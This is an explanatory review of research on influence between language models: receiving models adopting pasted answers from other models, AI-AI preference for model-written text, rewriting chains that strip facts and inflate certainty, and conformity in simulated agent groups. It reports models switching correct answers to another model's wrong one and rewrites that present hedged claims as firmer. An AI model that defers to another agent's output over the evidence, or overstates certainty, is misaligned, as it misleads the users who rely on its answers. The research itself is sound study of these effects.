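Claude Opus 5 would be harder to mislead with a pasted error than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. In a further test, half the claims were correct and the models had initially got those questions wrong. Opus adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 78%. When a credible source made the claim, the rates were 27% and 98%.

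Model-written text may have a further advantage when a model does the choosing. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items, one described by a person and one by a model. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Żatuchin reanalysed the final version of the experiment, which covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models served as both writers and choosers. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

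Żatuchin also asked whether models favour their own writing in particular, using the equation

share choosing the model's text = average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + own-model premium + remainder

where the premium applies only when writer and chooser are the same model. It came to 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would probably have detected a premium of about 3.4 points or more, so any favouritism towards a model's own text was small beside the general preference for model-written text.

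This is a reason to expect a receiving model to favor a pasted passage over the user's own wording of the same point, even if a different company made the receiver. However, the models tested are old, and picking a product differs from adopting a stance. Naming the author can also change how a receiver rates a text, but the direction varies. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated one text 0.77 higher when the label credited a rival model, while Gemini rated another 0.28 lower.

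### Asking for a second opinion

People may paste one model's answer into another to have it checked, but the reply is then not an independent opinion. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five receiving models questions with the evidence needed to answer them, and either showed or hid another model's answer. Of 2,667 questions that the receiving models answered correctly when the other answer was hidden, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong when it was shown. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and test. The researchers checked 82 of these errors and found that in 77 the receiving model gave the same wrong answer as the sender. The receiving models were imitating content, since unrelated mistakes would not match so often.

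Simple precautions did little to reduce these errors. Their number stayed about the same when the researchers labelled the message "unverified tool output" or removed the label. Telling the receivers to give priority to the evidence did not help, nor did having them answer before they saw the message. Shapira and colleagues found large effects of the stated source, but the claims in their study were mostly bare assertions, so the model had little else to go on. Gong and colleagues' messages contained reasoning and cited evidence, which may have mattered more than the label.

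Seeing the first answer can also help. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered the receivers' accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous wrong answers from other models did far more harm than unanimous right answers did good. Those messages gave answers without reasons, which may make a model doubt a right answer but may not help it work out one it had missed.

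Grading has a similar problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier score. The prompt also presented the task as a revision, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole drop.

Asking the second model afresh avoids this influence, but models tend to make the same mistakes anyway. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

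n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Shared errors also make pasting riskier. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that receives a wrong answer is more likely to adopt it if it already gave that answer a high probability, and similar models tend to produce such answers.

A person who wants a second model to answer independently and also check the first model's reply can ask it the question alone, save its answer, and then show it the reply. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the second model may still adopt a wrong answer from the first, but the person will have its original answer and can see that the two models disagreed.

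### An experiment on the whole route

No published experiment appears to follow an influence from one model through a person to a second model. Röttger and colleagues come close, but their study follows it only as far as human readers. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), in which models rewrite a text several times before people read it, also stops there.

The housing dispute could serve as a test. Every participant and every receiver would get the council's full file, so the facts stayed the same. A sender would write one reply in favour of the plan and one against it. The researchers would assign participants at random to the first three groups below, and the last group would need no participants.

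| Group | What the person reads | What the receiver gets besides the file |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | File only | A fixed, neutral question |
| Own question | File only | Whatever the person writes |
| Carried by a person | File and one of the replies | Whatever the person writes or pastes |
| Forwarded by software | No person involved | The fixed question and one of the replies |

The bare-question group is the control. It gives the receiver's usual rate of approval. The own-question group is needed because people have opinions about housing before they read any chatbot's reply. For each of the last two groups, the researchers would then calculate

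transfer = approval rate after the favourable reply − approval rate after the unfavourable reply

Suppose, using invented figures, that transfer is 20 percentage points when software forwards the reply and 8 when a person carries it. People would then have let through 40% of the influence. A share above 100% would mean that they had strengthened it, for instance by adding a slanted question to the pasted text, and a negative share would mean that they had mostly argued against it.

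Such an experiment would need many participants, because running one person's message 100 times gives a precise result for that message but little information about other people. It should also record participants' opinions before and after, and keep their exact messages. Researchers could then remove the pasted passages, run the receiver again on only what each person had typed, and measure how much of the sender's framing survived in the person's own words.

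## Chains in which models rewrite each other's text

A text that passes through many models can end up very different from the original, even if each model changes it only slightly. Researchers study such chains with a version of the telephone game, in which children whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. A chain is simpler than a group discussion, where models may converge by answering one another, or a network in which an idea changes as it spreads, so it allows a fairly clean test of whether a sender's slant survives repeated rewriting or is replaced by the models' own tendencies.

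### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps, starting from 20 human-written news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. The model got the same instruction at every step of a chain, either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They compared six models, all now old, and measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

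The instruction given to the model greatly affected how the text changed. One starting text was a furious message ending a friendship after an argument about military service. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message was shorter and calmer but still ended the friendship. When the instruction was to continue the text instead, after 50 rounds it had become a tribute to a friend who had died.

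To look for attractors, Perez and colleagues plotted each property's final value against its starting value and fitted a straight line:

final value = intercept + slope × starting value

A slope of 1 means the differences between the starting texts remained in full, and a slope of 0 means every text ended at the same value. The researchers defined an attractor's strength as 1 − slope and its position as intercept / (1 − slope), the value that another 50 steps would leave unchanged.

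Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, so an attractor's strength is more informative than its existence. Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and texts quickly became almost entirely non-toxic. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

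Results after one step were often a poor guide to results after many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first step but much more toxic by the ninth.

### A hundred steps with one model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara used longer chains and a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, a fresh copy of the model received the text with an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. One further step rewrote the result for a human reader. The researchers ran each chain 100 times.

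One starting text was a 195-word news article with 26 pieces of information about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 pieces survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The article shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always survived, but most quotations, percentages and hedged statements disappeared within a few steps. The final rewrite for a human reader did not restore any of the lost information.

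Another experiment used ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from one that offered a "tentative observation" to one that claimed "mathematical fact". A language model scored their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and converged near 4.4 with rewriting, as their range fell from 4.81 to 0.60. Hedged versions became firmer and assertive ones became milder, as would be expected if the receiving model returned the text to its own usual style. But some of the toning down may have been correction, because the most extreme version made plainly false claims, such as that sweeteners had eliminated the need for sugar.

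A text about personal data attributed three views on how organisations should handle it to people who held them. As models rewrote the text, the average number of views still present fell from 3.0 to 0.91. This may overstate the loss, since a view counted only if at least two of its keywords remained. The text also became less like a report of a disagreement and more like a guide to the subject, with its score for this rising from 1.33 to 3.29 on a five-point scale. Its score for advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, so the framing changed a good deal more than the stance.

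### Political arguments and emotions

One of the political texts was close to the housing dispute: it was about whether cities should allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods zoned for single-family homes. The other was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text gave one strong and one weak argument for the proposal, and one strong and one weak argument against it. Ghafouri and Ferrara chose the arguments using earlier research on what persuades people, then had a language model check their choices.

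The experiment tracked eight key words or phrases for each argument. After 100 steps, the texts contained 25% of those from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. The shares were similar for arguments for and against, at 19% and 20%, so a balanced text did not drift towards one side. The experiment did not test texts that were slanted from the start.

When each argument went through a chain alone, the strong ones had little or no advantage. The environmental case for apartments kept 34% of its key phrases alone but only 14% alongside the other arguments. Competition lowered retention by an average of 15 percentage points for the weak arguments and 3 for the strong ones, but there were only eight arguments, and the difference between these two drops was not statistically significant.

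To study emotion, the researchers wrote posts about leaving a job for a new one. Some varied in emotional intensity, rated from 1 to 7. The ratings fell from 6.75 to 3.65 for the most intense post and from 5.05 to 1.50 for the next, but only from 4.02 to 3.17 for the middle one. Other posts each expressed a particular emotion, and a language model judged which emotion was dominant at each stage. The table shows how often the original emotion was still dominant.

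| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Disgust mostly turned into hope or anxiety, and hope into joy. Anxiety and anger stayed almost unchanged over 100 steps, then often became hope in a single step when the instruction changed to addressing a human reader.

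### What readers made of the final texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each of the five kinds of content. Some read the original and others read the version that had been through the chain and the final rewrite. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while readers of the final version answered 42% correctly. Almost nobody in the second group could give the number of new jobs or name the councillor who opposed the plan, probably because the text they read lacked these details and not because they had forgotten them.

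Readers nevertheless found the rewritten sweetener texts more credible. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers also thought the level of confidence was more appropriate. Rewriting can therefore make a text seem more credible without adding evidence.

Readers' agreement that the text about the campus speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7, and readers found emotional posts less genuine. Support for hosting the speaker and for the library plan did not detectably change, but the chain seems to have changed what readers of the speaker text thought mattered. They gave more importance to safety, at 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.00, and were less sure of their own position.

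### A simple model of how slant fades

A simple equation can illustrate the return to a default:

s(next) = a + k × (s − a)

Here s is the text's score on some scale, such as assertiveness, and a is the receiver's default. The number k is the share of the text's deviation from that default that remains after one rewrite. This is an illustration, not a result from the experiments.

If the default is 4.4 and k is 0.5, each rewrite halves the gap between a text's score and the default. A text that starts at 7 falls to 5.7 after one step, 5.05 after two and about 4.5 after five. A text that starts at 2 rises to about 4.3 in five steps, so the difference between the two texts shrinks from 5 points to less than 0.2.

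If the models have different defaults, the last ones weigh most. For three models with a k of 0.5,

final score = 1/8 × original score + 1/8 × first default + 1/4 × second default + 1/2 × third default

Suppose the defaults are 3, 4.4 and 6, in that order. A text that starts at 7 ends at 5.35, or at about 4.2 if the order of the models is reversed. In the council's pipeline, the model that drafts the public notice would therefore have more influence on the notice's tone than the model that summarised the letters, unless the drafting model changes little. If its k is 0.9, its default has a weight of only 0.1.

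A later model can make a text more or less assertive, but it can't restore a fact it never received. If the first model leaves out the 80 cheaper flats described in the planning file, every later version will omit them too, unless a later model also has the file.

The experiments match this model only roughly. With a single default and a single k, all the emotional posts should have ended at the same intensity, but they ended between 1.06 and 3.65. The post that started as the second most intense also finished below the one that started as the second calmest, which cannot happen under the equation when k is positive.

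The speed of the change is also uncertain. In the sweetener experiment, the five more assertive versions began an average of 3.06 points above the five more hedged ones and were still 0.25 above them after 100 steps. If k were 0.5, the gap would have been below 0.01 after nine steps. For a constant k to leave a gap of 0.25 after 100 steps, it would have to be about 0.975. A text that started at 7 would then still score 6.7 after five steps. The change was probably uneven, since facts and emotional intensity both fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The end of a very long chain is weak evidence about how much slant survives a short one.

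### What fades and what builds up

As a sender's slant fades, the defaults of the models rewriting the text replace it. If most models have similar defaults, each rewrite pushes the text in the same direction, and replacing one model with another makes little difference.

Sending two housing summaries with opposite slants through the same chain would show how much of the slant survives. To find out what the rewriting models add, researchers would also have to compare both final notices with the planning file. The notices might agree closely because both now present a resident's guess about the drains as fact, and comparing them only with each other would miss that error.

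Some evidence suggests that different models do share defaults, at least in wording. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The texts settled into an attractor that alternated between two versions, so that each text resembled the one two steps earlier, even though the models could have produced new wording at every step. For example, in a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, "serves as a safeguard" became "acts as a protection" and then changed back.

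The cycle continued when the researchers alternated between four models from three companies, and when they varied the instruction. Llama-3-8B also assigned steadily higher probabilities to paraphrases written by other models, which suggests that the texts were converging on wording that all the models favoured. But the paraphrases kept roughly the same meaning, so this is not evidence that the models share opinions.

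Other mixed chains fit the simple equation less well. The equation always puts a mixed chain's attractor between those of the two models. When Perez and colleagues combined Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the attractor often lay between them, but not always. Either one model's text affects how the other responds, or the estimates are too noisy to show whether the equation holds.

Mixing models does not reliably preserve the facts either. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs became one about a car that received compensation after a rock hit it. When each translation used either Llama or Mistral at random, the texts lost more of their facts through French than with either model alone. Through Thai,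 the mixture did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. In a separate test of rephrasing in English, a mixture of three models lost the most.

### Shorter chains and other instructions

The sweetener score of 4.4 comes from one model with one instruction, and a hundred rewrites in a row would be unusual in practice. The council's pipeline, for example, has three models. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of a more realistic length. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small GPT-5.4-nano, each paraphrased their own output up to five times, starting with single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether each paraphrase expressed more or less certainty than the original. Its judgements agreed with the average human view better than a typical person's did.

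Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but the change in the radiology sentences kept growing. Haiku had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly flat for every model, and below 15% for all but Llama 3.3 70B.

The scientific sentences also moved both ways, which helps reconcile this result with the sweetener experiment, where certainty moved to the middle from both sides. In a single rewrite, every model except GPT-5.4-nano made between 50% and 75% of the hedged findings more certain and 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain. Most models seem to move certainty towards the middle while also raising it overall. The radiology reports also contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific sentences, so later steps had more left to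 remove. Belem and colleagues counted how many sentences changed, not how far they moved, so it is hard to say whether longer chains would have converged.

When the models were given stricter instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average bias largely disappeared, but many individual sentences still changed. This test covered only one rewrite.

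Reducing the randomness in how a model picks its words does not reliably help. It reduced the loss of facts in the translation chains that Mohamed and colleagues ran, but made changes in certainty more common in the paraphrases.

Models can preserve nearly all the facts in a message when told to pass on all of it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models this instruction and sent messages containing 12 facts through six steps. A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, including free prose. When it was also asked to analyse the message at each step, this share changed by less than two percentage points.

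A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. It did best with ordinary prose and an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. With a fixed set of labelled fields, it lost a fifth of the facts at the first step but fewer than 5 percentage points over the next five, compared with about 22 points over the same five steps in free prose.

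These results contrast sharply with those for the library article, although the models, texts and chain lengths also differed. Models told to share the important parts have to choose what to keep at every step, which probably explains much of the article's shrinkage. The wording of an instruction seems to matter less than the task. Perez and colleagues tried five phrasings of each of their instructions with one model and found similar attractors each time.

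Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In chains of the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name remained three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the simple equation, faithful copying means a k close to 1, so a sender's slant would survive along with the facts. Zeng did not test slant, but a model told to keep the housing summary's exact wording would presumably keep the word "overwhelming" too.

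## Opinion models and simulated groups of agents

Text moves in one direction along a chain, but in a group discussion every model both sends and receives text, and its own words can come back to it in other agents' replies. Researchers who simulate such discussions often compare them with mathematical models of how people form opinions. These mathematical models are a useful baseline because they describe influence alone, with agents that hold only the views they start with or take from one another.

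### Three classical models

Suppose the developer, the council and the residents in the housing dispute each have an AI assistant. A score from 0 to 10 records how much each assistant supports the plan. The developer's assistant starts at 9, the council's at 6 and the residents' at 0.

In DeGroot's model, from 1974, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, including its own:

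xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose the developer's and residents' assistants each split their weight equally between themselves and the council's assistant, which gives half to itself and a quarter to each of the others. After one round, the scores are 7.5, 5.25 and 3. The gap between the two extremes halves every round, and all three scores converge to 5.25. This is the average of the starting scores with the council's assistant counted twice, because both of the other assistants give weight to its opinion.

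Friedkin and Johnsen's model, from 1990, keeps each agent attached to its first opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(1)

The number sᵢ is the agent's susceptibility to influence. If it is 1, the model is the same as DeGroot's, and if it is 0, the agent never changes its opinion. If each of the three assistants has a susceptibility of 0.5, their opinions move closer together but never fully agree.

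In bounded-confidence models, agents ignore opinions too far from their own. If each assistant takes a plain average of all the scores within 4 points of its own, the developer's and council's assistants settle on 7.5 and the residents' assistant stays at 0. If the limit is 7 points, all three agree on about 5.2 after two rounds.

| Assistant | Start | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Bounded confidence (4 points) |
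|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 9 | 5.25 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Council's | 6 | 5.25 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Residents' | 0 | 5.25 | 1.9 | 0 |

These models only average opinions already in the group. If the three assistants all started at 6, they would stay at 6. Language models also have default views from training, so a group of them could drift away from a position that every agent held at the start.

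### Consensus in the wrong place

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. In each round, an agent saw its own last message and those of its neighbours in a network. Another AI model scored how strongly each message supported or opposed the subject, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

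The agents usually came to agree. In 315 experiments where the prompt gave each agent a numerical weight for its own opinion, the standard deviation of the final opinions averaged 0.083. It averaged 0.165 in 108 experiments without these weights, so some of the consensus came from the instructions.

DeGroot's model predicted the speed of convergence well. In theory, the number of rounds it takes for disagreement to halve is

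ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. It is close to 1 when agents have few neighbours or mostly trust themselves, and then agreement is slow. In the example with three assistants it is 0.5, which gives a halving time of one round. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured closely followed this formula.

The model predicted the final opinion no better than guessing, with 32% accuracy across three categories (for, neutral or against). Groups that began largely in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism tended to drift towards approval.

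A weak bias could explain why the agents converged at the predicted speed but not on the predicted opinion. Suppose that in every round, each assistant in the example also moves 5% of the way towards a default built into the model. Disagreement would halve in 0.93 rounds instead of 1, which would be hard to notice. But after 80 rounds, the starting average would have less than 2% of the weight in the group's average opinion, and the default would have the rest. This is only an illustration, and Yazici and colleagues did not fit such a model to their data.

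### When the majority outvotes the model's own bias

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) identified conditions under which a group of agents can settle on the opinion that its own model is biased against. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "open borders" and "closed borders" or "cats" and "dogs".

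The main experiments used groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' names and opinions. The agent then had to name the opinion it wanted to support. It did not see any arguments or its own previous choice.

The state of the group is

m = (agents supporting A − agents supporting B) / all agents

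so that 0 means an even split and 1 or −1 means that everyone agrees. When agents running Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first. When 90% of them started with the second, virtually every group stayed with it. But groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always moved to renewable energy, however they started. Llama 3.1 8B always moved to self-identification.

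De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all their results fitted one formula for the probability that an agent chooses opinion A:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and if it is 0, the agent chooses at random. The number h is the model's own bias. In a group of 50, a bias of 0.2 towards A has the same effect on an agent as five agents switching from B to A.

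For example, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. When everyone else supports B, it chooses A only 4% of the time.

To see where such a group settles, consider the next few choices. A fraction P(m) of them will be for A and the rest for B, so the balance among them will be 2P(m) − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops moving, apart from random fluctuations, when this equals the existing balance:

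m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses a line with a slope of 1. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross only once, on the side the bias favours. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable states, one for each opinion, and the middle one is a tipping point between them.

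A larger bias shifts the curve until the tipping point merges with the stable state on the disfavoured side. The curve then only touches the line, so their slopes are equal. This means that β(1 − m²) = 1, and therefore that |m| = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the equation gives the condition for a group to get trapped:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.2 is below it. A group of 50 with this bias gets trapped if about 36 or more agents start on the disfavoured side, and it then settles with about 47 agents there. Chance could eventually free such a group, but it may stay trapped for a very long time. A bias of 0.3 is above the limit, so the group would return to the favoured opinion even from a unanimous start on the other side.

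More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning. To test the theory, they chose 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with about 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed trapped from those where they recovered.

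The S-shaped pattern held for five versions of the prompt, three levels of randomness and groups of 20 to 500 agents. However, changing the prompt sometimes changed β and h enough to move an opinion pair across the limit, so the exact shares depend partly on the prompt's wording. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

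De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "misaligned" because the same group would choose differently from an even start, so the term applies even to a group that prefers cats and gets trapped on dogs. The experiments also leave out much of what happens in a discussion. An agent that could remember its last choice might keep it, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, and one that could read the majority's arguments might find them weak.

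### Agents that never change their minds

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that always supported one opinion, then removed them. With 35 stubborn agents beside 50 ordinary ones, the Gemma group switched from supporting self-identification to supporting biological sex classification, and did not switch back after the stubborn agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

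The theory also predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group. The same kind of calculation applies, because an ordinary agent responds to the balance among all the agents it sees, including the stubborn ones. If β is 2 and the bias is 0.2, about 20 stubborn agents can tip a group of 50. In some cases that De Marzo and colleagues studied, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary agents was enough. A small minority could also have the effect of a large one by posting more often, because agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents hold them.

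*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) tested stubborn agents that also gave reasons. Groups of 50 agents running Llama 3.2 discussed four policies for ten rounds. The ordinary agents started with scores of −1, 0 or 1 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could move by one point per round. Up to ten agents were stubborn and stayed at 2. The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved on average, and the last column gives the effect of adding ten stubborn agents.

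| Topic | No fixed agents | Ten fixed agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 | 1.13 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.92 | 1.15 |

On three of the topics, the agents moved well towards agreement even without fixed agents. The regulation topic gives the clearest evidence of influence because the group hardly moved on its own there, and even two fixed agents raised the average shift to 0.25. On the other topics, the ordinary agents nearly reached the end of the scale, so the difference may understate the fixed agents' influence. The researchers did not try fixed agents at −2, which would have shown whether a minority can also move the group against the direction it drifts on its own.

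Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language models amplify minority influence, because opinions in a Friedkin–Johnsen simulation with ten fixed agents moved by only 0.47. But they chose to give each simulated agent's first opinion half the weight. Without that weight, all the simulated agents would eventually have reached 2, so this comparison is weak evidence of amplification.

The ordinary agents' explanations also became more like those of the fixed agents. According to Berjawi and colleagues, the wording converged more than the opinions did, so someone who read only the messages would overestimate how much the group agreed. The two are hard to compare directly, though, because similarity of wording and strength of opinion are on different scales.

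### How group size changes the outcome

In many systems, agents meet a few others at a time and never see the whole group's opinions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole group, but groups nearly always settle on one word.

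The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate very large groups of agents that all used the same model. In the simulations, interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. The four models had almost the same preference between "his" and "her" before the game began, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his", while Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her".

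A group can reverse its agents' initial preference because each agent's preference depends on its history. An agent with an empty memory may favour one word, but after a few mixed results it may be quicker to switch to the other. Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more agents reversed this preference.

Larger groups made the outcome more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 60% of runs settled on "African" with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and effectively 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but chance averages out as the group grows, so even a slight bias in the agents' responses determines the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

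This fits with De Marzo and colleagues' results, even though a large group in their study could end up on either side. Flint and colleagues' agents all started with empty memories, whereas De Marzo and colleagues often started with a large majority for one opinion. In their analysis, Flint and colleagues also found cases where agreement on either word would be stable once a group reached it.

Testing a system with five agents could therefore be misleading about how it behaves with 500. But these results come from a game with points in which agents choose between two words. Flint and colleagues write that their measure of bias concerns coordination and does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Group size had the same effect in a version where agents also gave short reasons, although the researchers have yet to test whether reversals occur in that version.

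### Pressure in one direction

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash yes/no questions about green energy and two other topics. They told the model which answer it had given before, though they had actually assigned that answer, and what percentage of its ten peers disagreed. As disagreement rose, the model's chance of switching stayed low at first, climbed steeply and then levelled off.

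The first two columns below show what percentage of peers had to disagree before the model switched its answer on green energy half the time. The last two columns can be calculated from these thresholds. The average of the two thresholds measures the model's attachment to its earlier answer, and half their difference measures its lean towards yes or no. A model with no attachment would have an average of 50, because the same split among its peers would tip it whichever answer it started from.

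| Question asks about | Yes to no | No to yes | Average | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9 | 63.1 | 74.0 | 10.9 to yes |
| Beliefs | 68.9 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 0.4 to yes |
| Attitudes | 62.9 | 92.5 | 77.7 | 14.8 to no |
| Opinions | 80.1 | 61.9 | 71.0 | 9.1 to yes |
| Intentions | 76.5 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 3.8 to no |

The model tended to keep its assigned answer on every kind of question, but its lean varied from one kind to another. The "values" questions only asked whether the model valued green energy, so they do not test for a lasting disposition. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert relate the lean to human psychological tendencies, such as giving negative information more weight.

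The wording of the questions offers a simpler explanation for the largest lean. Two of the three attitude questions asked whether the model felt positive about green energy for a particular reason, either its morality or its financial benefits. A model that likes green energy for other reasons could sensibly answer no. On these two questions, 95% of peers had to disagree to turn a no into a yes, but only 65% and 55% to turn a yes into a no. On the third question, which did not specify a reason, the thresholds were 72% to turn a no into a yes and 67% for the reverse.

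In networks of 100 agents, the model's lean strongly affected whether a majority won over the rest. The researchers gave each network the question about financial benefits and started it with an 80% majority. When the majority said no, every network agreed on no within about five rounds. When the majority said yes, the minority survived in several types of network, including in all ten runs where every agent was connected to every other.

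Susceptibility also varies between models. On the financial questions, GPT-4o-mini switched when only 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed, while Gemini usually needed a large majority. Both models are now old. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that, in tasks with correct answers, an agent's accuracy fell when the agents opposing it were more numerous or more capable, or gave longer arguments.

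### Groups of different models

Agents that run on the same model share the same default, so a common drift toward it can look like persuasion. Mixing models with different defaults should make drift easier to tell apart from persuasion, but few studies do this. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debates between models, found that 81.5% of set-ups used one model for all the debaters and 27.8% used a mixture, with some using both.

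He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, tried to measure which language models influence which others. Five models wrote short posts for 20 rounds on the question "What kind of person is Noah?" The researchers treated Noah as a fictional person so that the models would have no existing opinion of him. They gave each model a different starting stance, scored how positive its posts were, and fitted the weights in the classical opinion models to these scores.

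The table shows the total weight that the other four models gave to each one.

| Model | Starting stance | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Negative | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Neutral | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Strongly positive | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | Positive | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | Strongly negative | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Mistral and Qwen are the most influential in both columns. However, neither started at an extreme, and other models may move toward a moderate opinion whichever model holds it. He and colleagues used only one assignment of stances and caution that another could give a different pattern. Rotating the five stances among the models would separate the effect of the model from that of its starting stance.

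The individual weights are even less certain. GPT-4o mini's weight on Llama was 0.01 in one version and 0.42 in the other. Once opinions have nearly converged, almost any set of weights predicts the next round equally well, so the later rounds add little information.

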